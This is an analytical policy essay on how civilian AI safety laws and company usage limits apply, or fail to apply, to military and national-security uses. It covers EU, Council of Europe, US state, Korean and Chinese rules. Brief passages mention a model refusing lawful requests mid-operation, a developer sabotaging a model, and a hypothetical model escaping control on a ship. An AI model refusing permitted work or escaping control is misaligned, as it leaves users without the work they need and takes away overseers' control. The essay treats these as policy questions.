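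Voluntary testing is also weak because a company can stop cooperating when the results are inconvenient. Several developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models and to make changes if it found safety problems. Cheverton reports that both the institute and the companies backed away from this arrangement after the institute found significant flaws.

### The exclusion of open-weight models

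American open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are reportedly exempt from the new framework (Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). This matters for spillover because a defence ministry can change such a model without asking its developer.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defended the exemption in *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Users can turn one open-weight release into thousands of variants, so a federal test of the original might be out of date within days. Oktenli would prefer the government to test the deployed system, including its tools, permissions and network access. He also sees an advantage for defence users, who can adapt open models without depending on a single vendor's policies.

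Oktenli is right that a test of the original release would not cover later versions. But if tests should cover the version in use, a military unit that modifies a model needs to test its own version, and a civilian rule for developers cannot make it do so. His second point helps defenders of civilian rules even less, because a vendor's policies are one of the main things that spillover is supposed to bring into the state.

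### Better reliability without limits on purpose

The US government wants some of the same qualities in its AI as civilian safety researchers do. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the national-security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The agencies are likely to welcome civilian work on these qualities, since a commander has no use for a model that invents intelligence reports or ignores instructions.

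Civilian safeguards are much less likely to carry over to state use when they prevent something the state wants to do. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's usage limits, and it would have similar reasons to reject a trained refusal that blocked a lawful mission. Even where a safeguard survives, the state does not have to rely on it. The Pentagon spent months testing ChatGPT's security before approving it for unclassified work, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

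More reliable software can also encourage greater use, so the total number of errors may not fall. Suppose that a military unit uses a model to summarise 1,000 intelligence reports a week, and the model makes a serious error in 4 percent of them, or 40. A civilian testing rule leads the developer to halve the error rate. If the unit then trusts the model with 2,000 reports a week, it will still receive 40 seriously wrong summaries. The testing rule also doesn't address whether the unit should use the summaries to choose targets.

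The improvement is still useful, because a state may want a reliable model but fail to pay for enough testing, particularly if it is in a hurry. Civilian rules can then lead to tests that the defence ministry would not have ordered. They are less useful for restraining a government that understands a system well and intends to use it harmfully.

### If the state builds or adapts its own

How much of a civilian rule still applies when a state uses AI depends on where the state gets its model. The table shows what would probably happen to three common safeguards.

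| Safeguard | Standard commercial edition | Government edition | Open-weight model that the state adapts | Model that the state trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety tests | Cover the product | Cover the base model, but perhaps not later changes | Cover only the original release, if at all | None |
| Trained refusals | Stay in place | The developer can change them | The state can remove them | The state decides |
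| Documentation | Describes the product | May leave out later changes | Describes the original release | The state decides what to record |

Defenders of civilian rules reply that few states can afford the last option at the frontier. The Pentagon has one of the world's largest budgets and had its own models, yet it moved to commercial ones. The growth in users does not allow a clean comparison of the two, because the technology improved in the meantime and the department's leaders pushed staff to use it. But Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, also told the conference Harper covered that "we don't have the capacity" in computing power for all the AI people want to use, and that the whole industry had the same problem. A department that struggles to run other companies' models would find it even harder to train competing ones. It would also lack the civilian customers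 developers hope will help them recover the cost of their data centres.

The argument about talent is similar, though harder to quantify. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and a few companies dominate that work. A government would have to hire these people away or pay their employers, and if it pays their employers, the rules on developers could still affect it. One official's experience suggests that a government that buys the same technology as its citizens still gets less from it. The official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could do the work of four hours on government systems, which lacked features such as access to the user's inbox.

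The cost of training keeps a state reliant on civilian models, and so exposed to civilian rules, only while it needs a frontier model. Stanley's answer to the shortage of computing power was to choose models of the right size for each task, and many of those could be small. A defence laboratory or contractor can afford to train a small model that recognises vehicles or sorts intercepted messages. Open-weight models remove most of the cost of training. A state that starts with one still inherits some of the developer's choices, such as leaving dangerous biological data out of the training set. It can remove a trained refusal fairly cheaply, but to restore missing knowledge it would need suitable data, which a weapons laboratory may well have.

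## The case for separate military and security rules

Many defence and security officials do not want civilian law or a supplier's terms to place more constraints on the state. Most critics and defenders of civilian rules would like the state to face more constraint, though they disagree about how much those rules constrain it now. The officials argue that the law of armed conflict suits the use of force better than product-safety law does, and that elected governments should decide what their forces may do. They also fear that restrictions built into software could fail during an operation, and that restraint by one country would help its rivals.

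### The law of armed conflict

Product-safety law is meant to stop products from hurting people. Missiles are designed to hurt people, so a product regulator would have to ban them or ignore their purpose. Under international humanitarian law, the legality of each attack depends on its target and on whether the harm to civilians is proportionate. These vary with the place and time of the attack, so testing a weapon before sale cannot establish whether a particular attack will be lawful.

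Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, which explains the law's military and national security exemption, calls public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI used in lethal force and other military activities. It justifies exempting national security on different grounds, namely that each member state is responsible for its own security and that security work has its own operational needs and national rules. The law of armed conflict covers little domestic surveillance, so the exemption leaves people with whatever protection against it national law provides.

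The US and Russian governments argue that autonomous weapons need no new military law either. The United States told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that humanitarian law "already provides the applicable framework", and that states should spell out how to apply it. The Russian Foreign Ministry says the law "does not need to be modernized or adapted". Israel also considers existing law sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

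In a UN working paper, the Russian Federation (2026) argues that the requirements of the laws of war apply to people, not machines, and that each state decides how its people keep control of weapons. A state might limit a weapon's targets, restrict where and when it operates, or make sure that someone can switch it off. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state must also check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but it need not tell anyone the result.

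The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) replies that the rules on attacks presuppose "context-specific human judgement". Suppose a commander sends out a drone for six hours to find and attack armoured vehicles. The commander can weigh the risk to civilians at launch, but not in the fifth hour, when refugees may be on the same road. The law holds the commander responsible but does not specify how long such a search may last.

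The ICRC accepts that existing law rules out some systems. If a weapon keeps learning after activation and its user cannot predict its effects, it may be indiscriminate by nature and therefore unlawful. The dispute is mainly about whether states should turn general principles into specific limits. Most governments at the Geneva talks in November 2026 wanted binding rules, but opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

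Russia also claims that AI weapons can improve compliance with the law. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Gerald Mako compared this claim with the war in Ukraine. Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable that gives the operator a link no one can jam. This is the kind of human control Russia describes, but Russian forces have used these drones to hunt civilians. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 percent more casualties than in 2024. Mako found Ukraine's use of AI more restrained.

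This is good evidence that a human operator does not guarantee lawful conduct. It is weaker evidence for new rules on autonomy, because deliberately attacking civilians is already a war crime and the existing law was not enforced in these cases.

The argument from the law of armed conflict also applies to fewer uses of AI than the exemption does. Humanitarian law doesn't govern whether a model in a defence ministry's personnel office sorts job applications fairly. An army could follow civilian rules when hiring staff without changing how it fights.

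### Who should decide

In February 2026, during the dispute over Anthropic's usage limits, Pentagon CTO Emil Michael argued that it was "not democratic" for one company to add its own policies, because Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". His January memo, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts.

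Michael also objected on practical grounds to negotiating exceptions one at a time. The Republic quoted him as saying "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the Pentagon might use AI for. A supplier that has to approve each new use gets a say in military plans as they develop.

The democratic argument has some force when a few companies control a technology that the state cannot get elsewhere. But it counts only against companies' usage policies, not against civilian law, because a parliament that applied an AI safety law to its own army would be acting as democratically as one that exempted it.

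An "all lawful uses" clause also protects people only as well as the law does. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that AI can combine location records, browsing history and social ties, each harmless alone, into a detailed picture of any American's life. TNW's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026) reports that he refused the clause because US law permits domestic surveillance. Michael replied that the country's surveillance laws came through the democratic process. They did, but legislators who wrote a law before such tools existed did not necessarily choose to allow them.

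Secrecy weakens democratic control further, because voters and most legislators cannot correct what they do not know about. The White House's June 2026 memorandum on AI in the security agencies, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, relies on an "unbroken chain of command" from the democratic process to the people who carry out a mission. It also orders a classified annex for sensitive matters.

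Officials can change some of the rules without Congress. Michael cited the Pentagon's regulations on autonomy as a safeguard. But Hegseth's memo created a board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. That power seems to cover the autonomy regulations, since the Pentagon wrote them itself.

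### Refusals in the middle of an operation

After US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked the contractor Palantir whether the operation had used its AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but it alarmed Michael, a top Pentagon official. He wondered what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" during the next fight. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also worried that a rogue developer could sabotage a model. The June memorandum directed agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify a system that their missions depend on.

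A model could plausibly fail in combat by refusing a lawful request to plan an attack, since such a request can look much like the ones developers train models to refuse. In Michael's account, however, nothing had failed. The argument also applies only to some civilian rules. A usage policy cannot stop a program from running unless the supplier has a technical means to enforce it, and a testing requirement applies before the software reaches a military unit.

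Michael wanted several suppliers, so that losing one would not disable the military, and guardrails "tuned for military applications" rather than no restrictions at all. The developer and the armed force could agree on the guardrails in advance and test them on realistic missions.

Removing refusals doesn't make a model reliable, and a soldier who would notice a refusal immediately may not notice that the software has identified the wrong vehicle. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons partly because he considered frontier models "not reliable enough" to run them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say a weapon trained on many landscapes, but tested and adjusted only in temperate Europe, could perform badly in the tropics.

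The US government largely agrees with its critics on reliability, since the June memorandum requires agencies to test for it. The Russian paper is less consistent, because it rejects reliability and explainability as "subjective, non-legal" ideas for international talks but then lists greater reliability among the ways to maintain human control.

### The advantage to rivals

Hegseth's memo describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and the June memorandum accuses competitors of using AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. On this view, a country that restrains itself gives the advantage to a less scrupulous enemy. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, made a similar argument for Europe in response to Pope Leo XIV's call for AI disarmament. TNW reported him as saying that as long as adversaries are threatening, "we do need to have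 our own capabilities".

Russia has a similar suspicion about the other side. Its working paper describes "responsible" military AI as a standard that would give certain countries complete freedom of action while holding back others. In 2025, the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI, and its *Explanation of vote* called an attempt to settle AI's future at the UN a "gross violation of national sovereignty".

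In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if the lead lasts, the rules slow innovation substantially, and the faster country ends up more secure. Abiri disputes all three. The performance gap between US and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, which suggests that leads are short. In a pilot of NIST's risk-management framework, 67 percent of participants said it had streamlined their processes. Weaker safeguards could make the faster country less secure by helping adversaries spread disinformation or giving small groups access to biological weapons.

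Abiri's first two points rest on evidence about commercial AI. Scores on general tests are weak evidence of whose drones work better, and a company that likes a voluntary framework might still find a mandatory one slow. A short lead can also matter a great deal in a war. If a rule delays a drone defence by three months, the army goes without that protection for three months, even if the enemy would soon have copied the system.

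But speed is an advantage only if the system works. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that governments may overestimate AI weapons for fear of investing too little, and then look for conflicts to test them in. Competition with rivals is therefore a strong argument against banning a useful capability, but a weak one against requiring a test that finds a serious defect. The argument also assumes that rivals will not accept the same limits, and an agreement could change that.

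### A military code informed by AI researchers

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who include a specialist at the US Army War College, want separate military rules that are stricter than the present ones. They criticise the demand for "meaningful human control" because nobody has defined how much control is meaningful, and they criticise the American standard of "appropriate" human judgment for much the same reason. They propose starting from how a system behaves.

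A military system would need extra oversight if it met two criteria. First, it must depend on machine learning or similar AI methods that create particular risks, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar places or getting worse after deployment. This excludes older weapons such as Israel's Harpy, a 1980s drone that homes in on radar signals in a fairly predictable way. Second, the system must use those methods to help select targets or apply force, including by advising a person who makes the final decision. This includes decision-support systems that many definitions of autonomous weapons miss.

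They make five recommendations:

- Ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, and ban or tightly limit AI advice on nuclear strategy.
- Set international standards for testing AI weapons, including performance in unfamiliar conditions.
- Ban "AI generals", which are systems that give orders to human soldiers.
- Clarify when data centres, models and researchers that serve both civilians and armed forces become lawful military targets.
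- Have universities and companies disclose military funding and keep civilian research separate from military work.

A voluntary consortium of governments would write the testing standards with AI researchers and revise them as the technology changed. Each government would test its weapons with its own staff, so it could keep sensitive details secret.

| | Exemption under existing law | Civilian law extended to armed forces | Simmons-Edler proposal |
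|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | The use of force in armed conflict | The system's civilian risk category or the model's size | AI that helps select targets or apply force |
| Who sets the test | Each state | Civilian lawmakers and standards bodies | Participating governments, with AI researchers |
| Who checks | Mostly the state itself | A civilian regulator | Each government, with the consortium possibly auditing |

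The proposal fits weapons better than a civilian law would, and it would give commanders information they need. Its enforcement is less convincing. A government could stay out of the consortium, or join and approve its own weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that the consortium could coordinate audits and verify compliance, but they don't explain how auditors would do this if governments kept the details secret.

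The ban on AI generals would also be hard to apply. A system that recommends a move to an officer with ten seconds to respond is not formally giving orders, but the result may be the same. The paper justifies the ban by appealing to "meaningful human control", the standard it had criticised as impossible to measure.

### Different rules or no enforceable rules

The four arguments for separate treatment support different rules for the military, and those rules can still be strict. But a state can use the arguments to defend having no enforceable rules. A rule is enforceable only if someone other than the person it binds can discover a breach and act on it.

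The June memorandum partly meets this test. Commanders answer to their superiors, and the memorandum orders a governance policy that should match the government's civilian AI rules as far as appropriate. But it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, which is normal for a presidential memorandum. Someone wrongly watched by an agency would have to rely on another law. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

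The clearest penalty in Trump's national security AI memorandum applies to suppliers. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless the agency grants a temporary waiver. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets this rule as aimed at companies that limit government use of their technology. The memorandum sets no comparable penalty for an agency that misuses AI.

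A government that wants separate rules to bind its forces could have someone outside the chain of command check compliance, such as an inspector with a security clearance or a legislative committee that meets in private. This would protect secrets and keep companies out of military decisions. The Russian paper instead opposes "arbitrary international oversight", leaves the regulation of companies to each state and makes information sharing voluntary. On those terms, a state could have detailed military rules and still be the only judge of whether it had followed them.

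## How wide the legal exemptions are

Most AI laws leave out military and security work, but in different ways. The EU exempts certain purposes, California and New York exclude a type of risk, and China regulates only services that companies offer to the public. A developer that sells to an army can therefore have duties under one law and none under another.

### What "exclusively" does in the EU AI Act

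Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems to the extent that they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on a system's purpose rather than its owner, so a defence ministry has no general immunity. If the ministry bought software to rank applicants for civilian office jobs, that software would probably not be exempt, because recruitment is hard to describe as an exclusively military purpose.

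In other respects the exemption is broad. It applies to any type of organisation, so a private contractor that runs a targeting system for an army is exempt just as the army is. It also covers some foreign systems, such as an American program that never enters the EU market but whose results a European air force uses only for military purposes.

The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", according to *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a paper by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. The final text adds national security, which extends the exemption to intelligence agencies. The Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a public guide to the law, describes the exempt systems as "exclusively designed" for these purposes, but the law does not require that. An army can buy ordinary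 civilian software and use it outside the Act, and a system designed for soldiers comes under the Act once police use it.

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act covers these mixed cases, although recitals only help courts interpret an EU law and cannot create duties on their own. A military system used for policing or humanitarian work, even temporarily, falls under the Act, and the organisation using it should make sure it complies. A supplier that offers one system for both military and civilian purposes should also make it comply, but armed forces and intelligence agencies can still use that system for exempt purposes without taking on duties under the Act.

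The word "exclusively" therefore constrains suppliers much more than armies. A supplier that wants to avoid the Act has to keep its military product separate from anything it sells to police or businesses. In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou doubts that keeping them separate would be profitable, and suggests that the exemption may matter more as a show of power than in practice.

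Whether a company would offer separate civilian and military versions of a model depends on how different they would have to be. Schwab and colleagues report an argument that AI rules mostly affect documentation, so a company can sell the same model with full paperwork in Europe and very little elsewhere. A military version without the paperwork would be just as cheap to offer. Vogiatzoglou's doubt about separate versions is more convincing for frontier models, where compliance might eventually require changes to the model itself.

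### General-purpose models sold to armed forces

Article 2 also binds companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based. The military exemption mentions only "AI systems", while the exemptions for scientific research and for work before a product's release mention "AI systems or AI models". The natural reading is that lawmakers deliberately left models out of the military exemption. On that reading, a developer that sells a model to the public would keep its duties as a model provider even if it also sold the model to an air force.

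These duties are heaviest for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this status for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions' rules on four subjects: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. Of those jurisdictions, only the EU has binding AI rules on all four subjects that apply across all sectors. But the detailed instructions for model providers are in a code of practice that binds only the companies that signed it, and the amending law of 2026 removed the Commission's power to extend such a code to everyone.

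These requirements apply to the model, not to the air force's missions. For example, a developer might have to assess whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, but not whether a customer chooses targets lawfully.

A model that a company trained solely for one defence ministry is a harder case. Read literally, the exemption would not cover it, because the exemption applies to systems, not models. The ministry would argue that Article 2 also protects each member state's powers over national security, and that regulating the model would interfere with them. The text supports both arguments, but the ministry's seems closer to what lawmakers intended.

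### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty focuses first on governments, unlike most AI rules, which focus first on companies. A state that joins must apply it to AI activities by public authorities and by private firms acting on their behalf, but has more freedom over how to deal with other private firms.

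Article 3 then removes much of what governments do with AI for security. It excludes "matters relating to national defence" completely. States also don't have to apply the convention to activities "related to" their national security interests, a looser condition than the EU's "exclusively". *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (Constantino and van der Linden, 2025) points out that the December 2023 draft exempted only the protection of "essential" security interests, but the adopted text dropped "essential".

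*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls the security clause a "blanket exemption". That fairly describes its effect on the convention's own duties, such as those on transparency and risk management, but the clause still requires security activities to respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law. The official explanatory report adds that any interference with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. It also says that the convention covers dual-use systems so far as they serve purposes other than national security, as well as police work that does not involve national security.

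The European Convention on Human Rights, which every Council of Europe member has joined, does not exclude national security. Someone whom an intelligence agency wrongly tracked with AI could therefore still bring a human rights claim, even though the exemption removes the duties meant to prevent the mistake.

### The federal exclusion in American state laws

California's SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk but has no specific military exemption. A California State Assembly analysis lists this exclusion among several exemptions that amendments added to the bill.

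Under the full text of SB 53, reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a sale to the Pentagon still counts as deployment, so the developer must publish a report when it supplies a new frontier model. But the exclusion lets the developer leave harm from lawful federal use out of its risk assessment. If a federal agency lawfully let a model carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, the developer would not have to treat the possible damage as a catastrophic risk, even if it ran to billions of dollars.

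The exclusion covers only lawful federal activity, so illegal federal activity and anything done by a foreign army or California's own police still count. Two of the law's four types of critical safety incident also don't depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. These are the theft, leak or alteration of a model's weights and the loss of control of a model, when either leads to death or injury. A developer whose model escaped control on a navy ship and injured sailors would therefore seem to have to tell California within 15 days.

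A less noticed clause at the end of SB 53 may matter more, because it gives federal agencies and their suppliers some power to create exemptions through their contracts. The law does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. For example, a contract might forbid a company to reveal that a classified edition of its model exists. If that edition is a substantially modified version, California would normally require a public report on it. The contract would override that duty but leave the others in place. The law does not define a strict conflict, but a contract that only made compliance expensive would probably not qualify.

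The definition also affects whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees with safety duties who report a serious public danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk", or a breach of the law. An employee worried only about a lawful federal use would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same exclusion. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York text is clearer than California's about governments that build their own models, because it defines a "person" as an individual, company or other non-governmental organisation. A federal laboratory that trained a frontier model therefore could not be a frontier developer.

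New York's exceptions cover academic research and Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium, but not military suppliers. A large developer must file a statement identifying its owners before operating a frontier model in New York, even if its main customer is the Pentagon.

Illinois followed in July 2026, when its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The act's definitions closely follow those in the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so it probably excludes lawful federal activity too. It is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An outside auditor could check whether a Pentagon supplier follows its own safety framework. But if the exclusion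 applies, the framework need not cover lawful federal use, and the auditor would have nothing to check there.

### South Korea, China and the United Nations

South Korea's AI Basic Act exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, in categories specified by presidential decree. This appears narrower than the EU exemption, because a commercial product that the army buys was not developed solely for defence and so could remain covered. The act's risk-management duties apply to AI businesses, including developers and companies that use AI in their services.

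China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. They exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so they do not need a military exemption. A Chinese company would have duties under the measures for its public chatbot, but not for a model it trained only for the People's Liberation Army.

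The General Assembly limited the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI to non-military matters. Neither imposes duties on anyone. The limit affects what the panel can study and what governments discuss in the dialogue. The panel could still report on a civilian model's hacking abilities, for instance, which defence ministries would no doubt read.

| Instrument | Who is bound | What is exempt | What remains covered |
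|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of AI systems, and providers of general-purpose models | Systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Mixed-purpose systems, military systems moved to other uses, and general-purpose models sold to the public |
| Council of Europe convention | States that join | National defence, and activities related to national security if the state chooses | Ordinary policing and other uses of dual-use systems |
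| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Risks from lawful federal activity, and duties that strictly conflict with a federal contract | Reports on models sold to government, and risks from all other users |
| New York RAISE Act | Non-governmental frontier developers | Risks from lawful federal activity, academic research and Empire AI | Reports, incidents and ownership statements, including for military suppliers |
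| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Probably risks from lawful federal activity | Safety disclosures, incident reports and independent audits |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop or use AI | AI solely for defence or national security, as specified by decree | AI that also has other purposes |
| China's generative AI measures | Providers of services to the public | Development and use without a public service | Public services, including those of military suppliers |
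| UN panel and dialogue | Nobody | Military AI | Study and discussion of civilian AI |

None of these instruments regulates an army's decision to use AI in combat, though they differ in how they treat its suppliers. A company that sells the same frontier model to the public and the armed forces keeps most of its duties under European and American state law. Critics who describe the exemptions as total overlook this. But most of those duties are to test and disclose, and the state laws let the company disregard much of what its federal customer might do.

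### Defence rules that nobody can count

Exemptions for defence and national security are common well beyond the best-known laws. Schwab and colleagues collected 101 AI laws, guidelines and strategies from their twenty jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They found that these exemptions recur across the sample, but did not publish a count.

They also excluded all defence and security rules from their data, because governments often don't publish them. For civilian AI, the researchers could search a country's laws and guidance, ask an outside expert to check the result, and then record that no rule on a subject existed. If a similar search finds no rules on military testing, the defence ministry may have none or may have classified them, and an outsider cannot tell which. Any total for defence rules would therefore have been too low by an unknown amount.

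Because some military rules may be unpublished, critics cannot show from published law that armed forces operate without rules. Governments also cannot show that the exemptions do no harm by citing rules that nobody else has seen.

The mapping also suggests that governments are sometimes willing to regulate themselves. Brazil's judiciary, for example, has a binding resolution on how its own courts adopt AI. More often, though, a state's duty is to monitor others. In the mapping, 46 percent of the provisions on assessing systemic risk assign the task to a public authority, and none of these specifically requires the authority to assess a model before release.

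### National security and public security

The limits of the exemptions are harder to draw for surveillance than for weapons, because police forces and intelligence agencies can use the same software on the same people. The AI Act covers police work, which it treats as public security, but exempts national security work from both its bans and its paperwork requirements.

The EU's Court of Justice has defined national security as the protection of "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society". This protection includes preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. But EU law describes public security in almost the same words, as Verfassungsblog points out. One regulation defines a threat to public security as a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, such as the functioning of its institutions.

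The Court distinguishes national security from public security by the seriousness and circumstances of the threat. A threat to national security must be serious and either present or foreseeable, whereas public security also covers the general and permanent risk of disorder and crime. Intelligence that a particular group plans to bomb a railway station this week would probably concern national security, but the constant risk of violence at any busy station would not.

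Vogiatzoglou objects that a company cannot apply this test when it builds and sells software, since it doesn't know what threats its customer will face. Agencies also increasingly work together, so one may collect images that another analyses. Governments have a motive to stretch the meaning of national security, too. Vogiatzoglou says officials made broad claims of national security to avoid EU oversight of Pegasus, spyware that takes over mobile phones. Critics of the AI Act fear similar claims about border control.

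Some authorities have softer rules even without making such a claim. The Act does not bind foreign public authorities that use AI while cooperating with EU countries on law enforcement, as long as they provide adequate safeguards for people's rights. *Automating Authority*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, lists several further exceptions, including a delay until 2030 for the EU's large policing and migration databases and widespread secrecy about how the authorities test and use AI.

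Statewatch, which campaigns against this kind of policing, obtained internal documents. One of them credits an informal group of senior police officers, the European Clearing Board, with "important changes" to EU governments' position on the Act, including on face recognition and on whether police must publish which AI systems they use. The group may have exaggerated its influence, but the document at least shows that police officers worked to get looser civilian rules.

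### The 2020 rulings on company data

In October 2020 the Court of Justice decided two sets of cases about governments that enlist private companies in surveillance. *Privacy International* concerned British powers to make telephone and internet companies give the intelligence agencies bulk records of their customers' communications and locations. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies store such records and, in France, analyse them automatically for signs of terrorism. The governments argued that national security was their own responsibility and that EU privacy law did not apply.

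The Court held that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. EU privacy law applies when a state orders a company to store, analyse or hand over data, because the company is then processing that data. It does not apply when the state collects the data itself without imposing duties on a company, although national law and human rights law still apply.

Under the judgments, governments could not require companies to hand over everyone's records, but they could order companies to store them temporarily during a serious threat to national security. The threat had to be genuine and either present or foreseeable, and a court or independent body had to be able to review the order. The Court allowed automated analysis on similar conditions, provided that the criteria were reliable and non-discriminatory and that a person rechecked any match before the authorities acted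 against someone.

This matters for AI suppliers because the AI Act leaves data-protection law in force. If an intelligence agency ordered a mobile network to search its customers' movements with an AI model, the AI Act might exempt the model, but the network would still have to comply with privacy law. Vogiatzoglou argues that privacy law also applies when an agency runs the software itself on data that a private company first collected. An agency that gathers its own data and analyses it on its own computers has the strongest claim to be outside EU law. Few agencies are likely to work only that way, since they depend on private industry for much of their technology.

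Privacy law covers less than the AI Act, however. It can stop an agency from obtaining records or require someone to review a match, but it does not require a supplier to build a human override into its product or register it in a public database.

Vogiatzoglou also argues, more boldly, that the AI Act's exemption for security work may conflict with the Court's case law. The Act exempts this work regardless of who does it, whereas the Court had limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity. A future ruling could therefore narrow the exemption, and an AI company that served an intelligence agency might then find that the Act had applied to it all along.

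A good reply is that the Court's 2020 judgment interpreted the scope of a particular privacy directive, which regulated telephone and internet companies. The AI Act is a different law, and it expressly exempts private suppliers. To overturn that exemption, a court would have to find that the EU's treaties or its charter of rights require lawmakers to regulate those suppliers. Constantino and van der Linden conclude more cautiously from the same judgment that the treaties did not force lawmakers to exempt national security. This claim is easier to defend, and it means that the exemption was a political decision that lawmakers could reverse.

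The Court has not yet ruled on the exemption and may not be able to for some time. The high-risk duties that companies would most want to avoid do not start until December 2027, and anyone who wanted to challenge a secret system would have to know that it existed.

### An army's drones at a railway station

A European company might build surveillance drones for an army, with software that detects people, tracks them across cameras and compares their faces with a watch list. The AI Act does not apply while the company develops the system and the army uses it to guard bases. The company must still meet the requirements of its contract and military standards.

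The army then lends the drones to the police for a week, because a football match will fill a city's main railway station. The drones are now used for public security, and recital 24 brings even temporary use for that purpose under the Act. The legal researcher Emanuele Gambula makes the same point about brief civilian use in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026). The Act applies even though the army still owns the drones. If soldiers flew them to help the police manage the crowd, the purpose would arguably still be public security, although the government might call it defence.

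The police, as the new user, are responsible for making sure the system complies. Until the high-risk duties start in December 2027, they have to observe the Act's bans and data-protection law. They would have to switch off live face matching unless one of the narrow exceptions applied. Constantino and van der Linden think that after that date a repurposed military system would probably count as high-risk and need a CE mark, the label that shows a product meets EU requirements.

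The police would struggle to arrange this in a week. Nobody assessed the system under the AI Act when the company built it. The company may have trained the software on classified footage, or on pictures of people who never consented, and may be unable to show an assessor the data. Software trained to spot intruders near a military base could also make more mistakes in a crowd of football supporters. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that an assessment at this stage comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers gathered the data or trained the model.

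Gambula argues that such a system has had some oversight, because procurement and certification standards for defence equipment are mandatory in practice. Meeting those standards might well show that the drones fly safely and the cameras work, but it is less likely to show whether the software wrongly matches people from one ethnic group more often than another, which matters much more at a station than at a fenced base.

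The company could have avoided the problem by designing the system for both army and police from the start. Once the high-risk duties applied, it would have had to make the system comply before selling it. But it would have had little reason to design for both unless it expected police customers.

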